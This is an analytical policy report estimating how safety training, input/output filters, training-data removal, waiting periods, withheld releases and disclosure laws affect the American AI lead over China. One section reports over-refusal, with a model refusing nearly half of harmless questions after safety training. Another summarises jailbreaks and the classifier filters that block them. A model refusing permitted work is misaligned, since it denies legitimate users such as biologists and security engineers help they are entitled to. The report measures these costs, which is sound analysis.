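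They then removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the reasoning tasks from the mixture lowered the MATH500 score from 93.1% to 90.6% and the LiveCodeBench score from 33.7% to 30.1%. Training in separate stages therefore accounts for some of the tax, but only a few points here, far fewer than the 30 points that Xie and colleagues recovered on the 7B model by rewording DirectRefusal. Badly matched examples seem to do more damage than the order of training, though the comparison is loose because the two teams used different models and training methods.

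Over-refusal has proved harder to remove. Sun and colleagues started with a model that refused 4.7% of harmless questions chosen to look dangerous. After safety training, it refused 47.7%. When they added harmless examples to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, and the average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, so the model would wrongly refuse a far smaller share of all requests. But better training can't fully solve this problem, because a security engineer and a criminal may type the same words. If any part of the alignment tax comes from safety itself, over-refusal is the most likely part.

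### Filters on a deployed model's inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained two smaller models on them. One checks what the user asks, and the other checks the main model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway.

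Filters don't change the underlying model's ability, so they need a different test from safety training. The test should measure how much computing power the filters use and how many harmless requests they block. In Anthropic's tests, filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden questions) from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about four requests in every thousand.

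Anthropic's successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks most traffic with a simple detector that reads internal activity the main model already produces, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. This cut the added computation by more than 90% in about a year, to about 1%. Wrongful refusals fell to 0.05% of traffic.

These percentages apply only to the compute that serves customers. If a developer uses half of its compute for customers and half for research and training, a 23.7% overhead on the customers' half is 11.9% overall. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a delay of about one month, using the conversion in the previous section. With the newer system, the overall overhead is 0.5% and the delay is little more than a day. Both figures assume that the developer takes the compute from research instead of passing the cost on to customers.

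Filters work only when the developer runs the model on its own or its partners' computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters. A developer that wants to limit what such a model can do has to change the model itself.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this extra training. The company traced the rise to security material in the training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release but kept the general coding tasks.

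Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained on the full data. Each model received the source code and compiled copy of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. With three attempts at each task, the version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%.

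The cut is modest in absolute terms. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% on the same test, so the extra training added 57.2 points and the data removal erased about a sixth of that gain. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model couldn't solve doubled from 9.5% to 19%. A model that can break into four out of five test programs is still dangerous. Data removal can probably achieve only so much, because hacking depends heavily on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

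The effect on the model's general ability is less clear, because Maier's and Constantin's accounts compare the two versions only on hacking. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. That is close to the best American models' scores, so any general loss was too small to make it uncompetitive. A full measurement would also run both versions on the same coding and mathematics tests.

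Moonshot accepted this loss of capability even though a Chinese competitor was close. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test, so removing the data put Kimi K3.1 Pro behind a model it would otherwise have beaten. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its motives may have been mixed, since AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that China had proposed rules a week earlier that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. Whatever the reason, the case is evidence against the assumption that only American developers give up capability for safety.

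### Which losses could change the balance

A loss of general ability affects both economic and military competition, because the reasoning a model uses on a mathematics benchmark also helps it write software, plan logistics or do AI research. If safety training reduced the coding ability of every American model by even a few points, American companies would have a slightly worse product to sell and slightly worse help in building the next one. Results from the best 2026 methods suggest that this loss is small and may shrink further. Both teams published their methods, so developers in either country can use them.

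Removing a model's ability to hack or design weapons has little effect on most of the economy. The main exception is computer security, because defenders use the same skills as attackers to find flaws in their own software. Over-refusal does economic harm, even though it comes from trying to remove only dangerous abilities. It mainly affects legitimate users such as biologists and security engineers.

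Dangerous abilities matter a great deal to a military balance, but the armed forces don't have to use the public version. A government with access to Moonshot's unrestricted version would have lost nothing. A developer that relies on filters can switch them off for an approved customer. A safety requirement therefore changes military strength through these intended losses only if it also covers government and internal use, or if the developer never builds the unrestricted version.

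Dividing the points lost by the points the developer gains each month on the same test gives a rough loss in months, which can be used in the lead formula. If the step from Kimi K3 to the unrestricted K3.1 Pro took three months, Moonshot was gaining 19 points a month, and giving up 9.5 points set back its public model's hacking ability by about two weeks. The estimate is crude, since scores usually rise more slowly as they approach 100%. The American lead in hacking would have grown by the same amount if Moonshot's model were China's best, but DeepSeek's scored higher, so the effect on the national lead was smaller.

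## Measuring what training delays, waiting periods and withheld releases cost

The length of a delay is easier to measure than a loss of performance, but the progress lost depends on what the developer's researchers can do in the meantime. A developer that waits six weeks before training a model may lose six weeks of progress or only a few days.

### Four points at which a model can wait

A developer trains a new model, starts using it internally, uses it to help develop the next model, and releases it to the public. A safety requirement can delay any of these steps.

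| Wait before | What stops | What continues | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | the training run for the next model | experiments, work with existing models, sales | a later next model |
| Any internal use | all work with the new model except safety testing | work with older models | slower research, and slower work elsewhere in the company |
| Use on a successor | capability research with the new model | safety research and other work with it | slower capability research |
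| Public release | sales of the new model | research of every kind | revenue and users |

Of these delays, only the wait before release doesn't slow capability research right away. It can still slow research later, because a late release can reduce the revenue that pays for chips. Suppose it leaves a developer with 5% less compute than it would have had. If compute grows fourfold a year, that sets the developer back about two weeks, using the earlier conversion from compute to months.

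How far a waiting period sets a developer back also depends on what it blocks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule for checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90. Training would continue during the wait. annawang decided against blocking the next round of training as well, because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better algorithms would accumulate during the wait and the developer could use them all at once when training resumed.

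### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted waits at three of these four points. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay also proposed federal legislation and is part of a wider plan that includes coordination with China.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on the capabilities of future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls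 for AI guardrails in new essay*). This wait is an experiment and could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

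Under these measures, Anthropic's researchers could use a new model to improve its successor after two weeks, but the public might wait much longer for access to the new model. The measures therefore probably reduce the company's sales more than they slow its research.

Amodei nevertheless calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month one.

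Those percentages are the most of its lead that the United States could lose, and the true loss is probably smaller, because the lead depends on whichever American company reaches a capability first. If Anthropic would have reached it one month before the next American company, a six-week delay at Anthropic sets the United States back by only one month, provided the other company keeps to its schedule. If another American company would have been first anyway, the national lead doesn't change. A delay at one company mostly affects its position among its American competitors.

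It is also hard to know when Anthropic would otherwise have started. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company might have finished some pretraining runs and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. In that case, part of the delay would have happened anyway and wouldn't be an alignment tax. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose such a pretense. Anthropic did make other sacrifices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

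### Why six weeks without pretraining may cost only days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how long Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities. The median was 2 to 3 days, or one day of lost progress for every 14 to 21 days of waiting (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

This doesn't contradict Amodei, because Anthropic's next model may arrive six weeks late while the more dangerous models after it arrive almost on time. Anthropic stopped one training run, but its researchers can keep running experiments and improving algorithms until January, and the run can then use those improvements. If training compute grows fourfold a year, starting six weeks later also lets the run use about 17% more compute.

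AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for rapid progress after a restriction on training compute. The restriction has to end suddenly, or developers have to evade it, and progress has to be able to get most of the way back to where it would have been without the restriction. A six-week delay with a planned end probably meets both conditions, but a restriction that lasts for years, or that a government lifts gradually, might not.

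The structure of the AI Futures Model may also make the estimate too low. The model calculates capability by multiplying the training compute a developer has used so far by the efficiency of its current software. Six weeks without pretraining hardly change total compute, while software efficiency keeps rising. But the formula applies each software improvement to all past training immediately, whereas a real developer has to train a model with the new method before benefiting from it. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the delay, but only slightly.

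The AI Futures Project wants a much stronger slowdown than Anthropic's, so a low estimate suits its argument. Even so, its reasoning is sound as long as research continues at full speed. If Anthropic had stopped all capability research for six weeks, it would have lost close to six weeks. The estimate of 2 to 3 days also covers only the pretraining delay, and moving more than 100 people away from model-building could easily set Anthropic back by more than that.

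### Why short waits add up

The same forecasters expect a longer delay from the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Lifland estimates the delay to two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before a new model may assist AI research | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
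|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for legislation) | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay but sets the developer back several times as much. One reason is that the wait takes away a tool that speeds up research, while the pretraining delay leaves researchers with all their tools. The wait also recurs with every new model, so the developer never gets an unrestricted period to catch up.

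A simple calculation shows how the losses accumulate. Suppose each new model lets researchers work *m* times as fast as they could with the one before. During a wait of *w* days they keep working with the older model, at 1/*m* of the speed they could have had. Over *n* new models:

total delay = *n* × *w* × (1 − 1/*m*)

If researchers must wait 14 days to use a new model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, they do only as much in that time as they could have done in 9.3 days with the model, so they lose 4.7 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits would then add up to a delay of 28 days.

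| Research speed with each new model, compared with the last | 14-day wait, six models | 60-day wait, six models | 90-day wait, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 8 days | 33 days | 49 days |
| 1.5 times | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| 2 times | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |

The middle row is close to the AI Futures Project's estimates for the second milestone. The match is partly luck, since the six generations and the factor of 1.5 are both guesses, but it suggests that the project's estimates are reasonable if AI speeds up research this much. The total delay could range from zero, if new models didn't help researchers at all, to the full 84 days of six 14-day waits, if research were impossible without the newest model.

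The formula assumes that each wait ends before the next model arrives. If models arrive faster, researchers fall further behind. With a 90-day wait and a new model every 45 days, they would always be two generations behind the newest model. If each generation makes them 1.5 times as fast, they would work at 44% of full speed, rather than the 67% they would reach if they were one generation behind. But the formula ignores the extra chips the developer receives during the delay, which would make the delay shorter.

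These delays could shrink the American lead considerably. Suppose a law imposes the 60-to-90-day wait on every American developer and no Chinese one, and that the lead would otherwise have stayed at six months. If none of the delay carries over to China, the lead falls to about four months at the first milestone and to between 1 and 2.5 months at the second. If half carries over, the lead is about five months at the first milestone and between 3.5 and 4.3 months at the second. A 14-day wait on every American developer leaves a lead of just over five months at the second milestone, even if none of the delay carries over. Anthropic's own wait binds only Anthropic, so it should reduce the American lead by less than this nationwide wait would.

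### What the estimates depend on

Lifland calls the assumptions behind the 60-to-90-day estimate generous. The estimate assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. A real rule might apply only to models that are "significantly" more capable, so a developer could avoid it by making many small upgrades. annawang's proposal tries to prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains eventually add up and trigger a new wait. The forecasters also report wide uncertainty around every median.

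The delay also depends on when the waiting period starts. Anthropic's 14 days begin when training ends. If a rule let the developer start counting from an earlier, similar checkpoint, part of the wait would overlap with the remaining training, so it would delay the release less.

The assumption with the largest effect is that AI can greatly speed up AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that new algorithms come from compute spent on experiments. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the paper's model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. The paper calls its assumption contestable and notes that it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.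 If the assumption is right, a rule about which model may assist researchers would slow progress very little, because AI assistance doesn't limit progress.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts it as an advantage that waiting periods slow progress most when AI is improving itself quickly, which is also when the danger is greatest. Anyone who doubts that AI will improve itself quickly should expect the rule to cause little delay, and so has less reason to oppose it. But the same effect makes waiting periods risky for a country worried about its lead, because they would slow it down most in the kind of race where a few months could be decisive.

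Waiting periods are mild next to some alternatives. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, for AI research, companies be allowed to use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare such rules with a cap on the share of compute a company may spend on capability research. The cap slows research immediately, while the wait has its main effect later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by a year. This delay is about twelve times the longest that the forecasters expect from a 14-day wait.

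Each of these rules needs someone to decide what counts as capability research. An engineer who asks a new model to speed up training code may be helping to build its successor or running a safety experiment. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could learn to tell the difference with some practice. If they can't, the wait will hold back research either less than estimated, because developers evade it, or more, because it blocks safety research too.

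### Withheld releases and the shutdown of June 2026

Delaying the release of a finished model does not directly shorten the leader's lead, because a country reaches a capability when one of its developers has a model that has it, even if nobody can buy that model. The delay may even lengthen the lead, by up to the length of the delay, if Chinese developers are waiting to distill the model.

The leader loses revenue and adoption instead. *How to pace the US frontier* favors rules that let a company keep selling a model before its own researchers may use it, which protects revenue and gives the public time to adjust. Anthropic's November measures do the opposite. Investors didn't seem alarmed, however. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is weak evidence that the pause will cost Anthropic little, since investors were also reacting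 to the staff moves, the tighter security and a weekend of rumors about a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

In an earlier case, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models had launched three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The government issued the order as an export control, citing national security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

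According to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026), the reason was a jailbreak that let users search software for security flaws. Anthropic objected that the problem was minor and that competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had it too. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on July 1 that the Commerce Department had allowed the models to return. The shutdown had lasted nearly three weeks.

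The order banned only foreign users, but in practice it became a ban on all customers. A cost estimate based only on the order's text would have missed every lost American sale. Customers did have substitutes, because the order named only the two new models.

The effect on research was probably much smaller. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it didn't require American employees to stop using the models. If foreign nationals did 30% of the company's research and the new models made research 1.25 times as fast, those employees' 19 days without the models would have delayed the company's research by about one day. The real numbers could be quite different, but the delay would be far shorter than 19 days unless the company's research depended heavily on both the new models and its foreign staff.

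A developer can prepare for a planned delay, but not for an order that arrives three days after a launch. Planned delays may also prevent some forced ones. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace could match or even beat a sprint. Whether it does depends on how many setbacks the extra care prevents. A delay that loses six weeks of progress breaks even if it lowers the chance of a six-month setback by 23 percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work. If the delay loses only three days of progress, as the AI Futures Project's model suggests, a reduction of less than two percentage points is enough.

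## Estimating the cost of disclosure and testing laws

The first American laws on the most advanced AI models require developers to publish safety plans, summarize test results and report serious incidents. They don't make developers wait, so the cost is mostly staff time and testing. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the cost of such rules at 1% to 2% of the cost of training a model, which works out to less than a week of the American lead. Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the cost could be much larger, because compliance slows everyone in a company.

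### What California and New York require

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

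Both laws cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The laws are about catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. The table lists a large developer's main duties. It uses the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, and the amended text of the New York law in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

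| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | publish it, follow it and review it every year | the same |
| Report on each new model, with a summary of risk assessments | publish it before or at release | the same |
| Risks from the developer's internal use of its models | send the state a summary, normally every three months | the same |
| Critical safety incidents | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
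| Whistleblowers | don't retaliate, and provide an anonymous internal channel | no equivalent duty |
| Registration | none | file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law requires the government to approve a model. A developer can publish its report on the day of release, and the system card that many developers already publish with a new model can serve as the report. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, so researchers can start working with a new model before the report exists. Both laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details, which limits how much a foreign rival could learn from the documents.

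The laws don't set a minimum amount of testing either. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a promise to test for a month before release becomes a legal duty. The developer can weaken that promise later if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The cost of either law therefore depends partly on what each company chooses to promise.

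### Bills in Congress

The closest federal counterpart is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would also replace differing state rules on catastrophic risk with a national standard. The bill grew out of a broader draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

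Senators were drafting a stronger bill that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

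### Alexander's estimate

Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work at higher salaries. He also guesses that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the low end of that range, testing would add 0.1% to the cost of training.

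People at AI labs told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and technology that tracks where chips are, which he expects safety campaigners to request next. The FRONTIER Act now proposes the audits.

The earlier conversion from compute to months can use the growth rate implied by Alexander's own rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. The results below assume that the extra cost proportionally reduces the compute a developer can afford.

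| Extra cost | What it represents | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | testing alone | 4 to 8 hours |
| 1% | testing, staff, complexity and delay | 1.6 to 3.2 days |
| 2% | the same, plus audits and chip tracking | 3.1 to 6.3 days |
| 10% | the 1% estimate, if it is ten times too low | 15 to 30 days |

The answer is similar if compute grows fourfold a year, since a 1% overhead would then cause a 2.6-day delay. Even a 10% overhead would shorten a six-month lead by only a twelfth to a sixth, assuming none of the delay carries over to China.

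The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion, estimating that compulsory tests before release would probably cost the developers of the most powerful models less than 0.5% of upfront training costs. By Alexander's rule, that is less than a day or two. Alexander and the Center both favor safety rules, so neither is a neutral judge of their cost.

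Their percentages are close, but their dollar amounts differ. The Center cited a prediction that training costs would reach $1 billion by 2027, and 0.5% of that is $5 million. If a company spent Alexander's $25 million on testing a $1 billion model, the overhead would be 2.5%, or four to eight days. Alexander also compares a year of testing with a single training run. A better comparison would be with the developer's total yearly spending on compute, since money spent on testing could have paid for experiments as well as the final run.

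A more important problem is that both estimates include work developers would do anyway. The California and New York legislatures both found, when passing their laws, that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Krishnan also notes that the big labs spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models. For a company that already does this safety work, a disclosure law adds the cost of filing documents, meeting deadlines and having a lawyer check every public statement. The law would cost more in a close race, when a company might otherwise drop some of its tests. Even then, SB 53 would let the company rewrite its framework, as long as it did so publicly.

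### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but thinks a company can't keep safety compliance separate from the rest of its work. Researchers have to answer the evaluators' questions, managers have to coordinate with more people, and each round of improvements takes longer. Krishnan calls this "coordination friction" and thinks the delay matters especially if AI systems start to improve themselves.

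Suppose, for example, that a lab with 1,000 staff assigns ten of them to compliance, a direct cost of 1% of its working time. If the other 990 each lose one hour of a 40-hour week to documentation and meetings, the lab loses about another 2.5%. An estimate based only on the compliance team's budget would miss most of the cost.

Friction also affects the lead differently from a higher training bill. An extra 1% on every training run makes each model arrive a few days late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. If research itself becomes slower, the developer falls further behind for as long as the rule lasts:

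| Permanent cost | Behind after one year | Behind after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more compute for each model | 1.6 to 3.2 days | 1.6 to 3.2 days |
| 1% slower research | 4 days | 11 days |
| 5% slower research | 18 days | 55 days |
| 10% slower research | 37 days | 110 days |

The figures for slower research are upper limits because they assume that all progress depends on how fast staff work. Some progress comes from new chips, which compliance work doesn't delay. Krishnan's objection could still matter, because a 10% slowdown that lasted three years could use up more than half of a six-month lead.

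Krishnan's evidence that the friction is large comes from Facebook, whose legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. Krishnan asserts that the strain on the business is far greater than that 2.5% share suggests, which is plausible, but offers no measurement of it. The comparison is also loose, because a corporate legal department handles contracts, patents, lawsuits and privacy rules around the world, while SB 53 covers one kind of risk. Krishnan concedes that the department may prevent enough trouble to be worth the slowdown.

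Even if Krishnan is right about Facebook, the example doesn't refute Alexander's 1% figure. To reach that figure, Alexander multiplied the direct cost of testing by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay. With the same multiplier, a legal department with 2.5% of Facebook's staff would slow the company by 25%, so the example would count against Alexander only if the lawyers slowed it by more than that. But the multiplier is based on informal conversations with people at AI labs, so it could easily be too high or too low.

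Krishnan also suspects that compliance work would put off the brilliant 22-year-olds whom the labs want to hire. A commenter on the post disagreed, saying the strong AI researchers they knew generally wanted to build advanced AI with some care, and many had moved to Anthropic. The commenter admitted that this sample was biased, and Krishnan gives no hiring data.

Support from a developer is some evidence that the costs are bearable. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside audits. A company that expected audits to cripple its research would be unlikely to support them. But OpenAI may be willing to accept some burden in exchange for a single national standard, or may expect the audits to burden its competitors more.

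Records of how researchers spend their time would do the most to settle the dispute. If the hours that SB 53 requires fall almost entirely on lawyers and safety testers, Alexander's estimate is about right or too high. If researchers run noticeably fewer experiments, or wait longer to use a finished model, Krishnan has a point. Analysts could also compare the same companies before and after New York's law takes effect in January 2027, although most of them will already be complying with California's. Or they could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, since the smaller ones have far fewer duties. But there are few such companies, and the pace of AI research is changing so quickly that a slowdown of 1% or 2% would be very hard to detect. A slowdown of 10% or more should be easier to see.

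### Whether the rules will accumulate

Krishnan also worries about a "regulatory ratchet", in which governments keep adding rules and seldom remove them. Alexander considers a version of this with ten separate burdens. By his rule of thumb, ten requirements that each add 1% to the cost of a model would delay it by 16 to 32 days in total. Ten that each add 10% would delay it by five to ten months, enough to erase most or all of a six-month lead. Accumulating rules are therefore a serious danger only if each rule costs much more than Alexander thinks, or if there are a great many.

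By October 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting laws to oversee frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law allows its regulator to consider additional reporting requirements.

The costs probably grow more slowly than the number of laws, because the laws overlap. New York rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, and the topics it requires a safety framework to cover are now almost the same as California's, so a developer can use much of the same document in both states. Either state can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. The federal bills would override state laws, which could reduce total paperwork even though the bills would add audits.

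Krishnan's historical examples include financial regulation after the 2008 crisis and aviation security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In both cases strict rules followed a disaster, so the examples are good evidence that governments tighten rules after a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that mild disclosure rules become strict on their own.

A different type of rule would matter more than another disclosure law. If the Senate's draft became law and the government used its power to block a model, the developer would face a delay of unknown length, as Anthropic did in June 2026. That risk can't be expressed as a percentage of training costs.

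### Rules for people who use AI

Other AI laws put most of their costs on users instead of developers. Alexander's example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which he says requires schools, hospitals, businesses and other institutions that use AI in decisions to assess every year whether the AI might discriminate. They also have to notify the people affected, explain the AI's inputs and methods, and give them a chance to appeal.

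These costs rise with the number of users. If 50,000 organizations each spent $10,000 a year on such assessments, the total would be $500 million, or 20 times Alexander's testing budget for a large developer. The greater loss may come from organizations that decide not to use AI. Alexander also fears that some start-ups would fail, and that a single company with lawyers who can handle the rules would come to dominate some markets.

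A law like this barely changes how many months the United States leads by, because it doesn't delay any American model. It could shorten the lead indirectly if weaker sales left developers with less money for chips. Its main effect would be on how widely Americans use AI. Alexander thinks China hopes to win on adoption, by putting slightly weaker models to work in factories, schools and drones sooner than the United States does.

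Krishnan says regulation already reaches the companies that apply AI, citing the Colorado act, a Washington bill on deepfakes, and a Utah bill that makes chatbots identify themselves as AI. A company that sells AI products across the country may well find it exhausting to comply with all three. But none of them addresses catastrophic risk, and repealing SB 53 and the RAISE Act would leave that burden in place.

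## Finding which country the same rule burdens more

The burdens estimated so far fall mostly on American developers. A rule with the same terms for both countries would delay Chinese developers too. It could delay either side more, because the two countries' developers have different amounts of money, chips and secrets, and distribute their models in different ways.

### Fixed costs and compute overheads

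A fixed cost burdens the developer with the smallest budget most. The $25 million that Alexander allowed for testing is 0.1% of a $25 billion training run but 5% of a $500 million run. If compute grows fourfold a year for both developers, that cost sets the larger one back about six hours and the smaller one about 13 days.

Fixed costs therefore tend to favor the United States. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The testing bill would be a small burden for Alibaba, at about 0.14% of its average yearly spending under that plan. It would be a larger burden for start-ups such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. It would also burden small American developers, but that wouldn't affect the national lead, because none of them is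 at the frontier.

Legislators often exempt small developers from such costs, and an exemption can shift the heavier burden to the other country. An international rule with SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue could cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but exempt a Chinese start-up whose model is only a few months behind theirs.

A compute overhead that takes the same percentage from every developer causes a longer delay for those whose compute is growing more slowly. If American compute grew fourfold a year and export controls held Chinese growth to 2.5-fold, a 20% overhead on both sides would add 0.8 months to the American lead.

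Developers with spare chips can avoid some of the delay, but Chinese developers have few to spare. Tech Policy Press notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for them to serve users while training their next models. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin describes the shortage as a managed condition whose burdens include the engineering time Chinese labs spend adapting their models to domestic chips. The labs might have to adapt safety software too.

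The shortage has also made Chinese developers good at saving compute. Chan's examples include models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and number formats that take up less memory. The same skills could reduce the compute that safety filters need. A rule that sets a target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, would let developers benefit from those skills, while a rule that prescribes a particular filter might not.

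### Limits on capability

A ceiling on capability restricts the leader first, because the follower hasn't reached it yet. OpenAI proposed such limits in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wanted the shared measure to be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Labs would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

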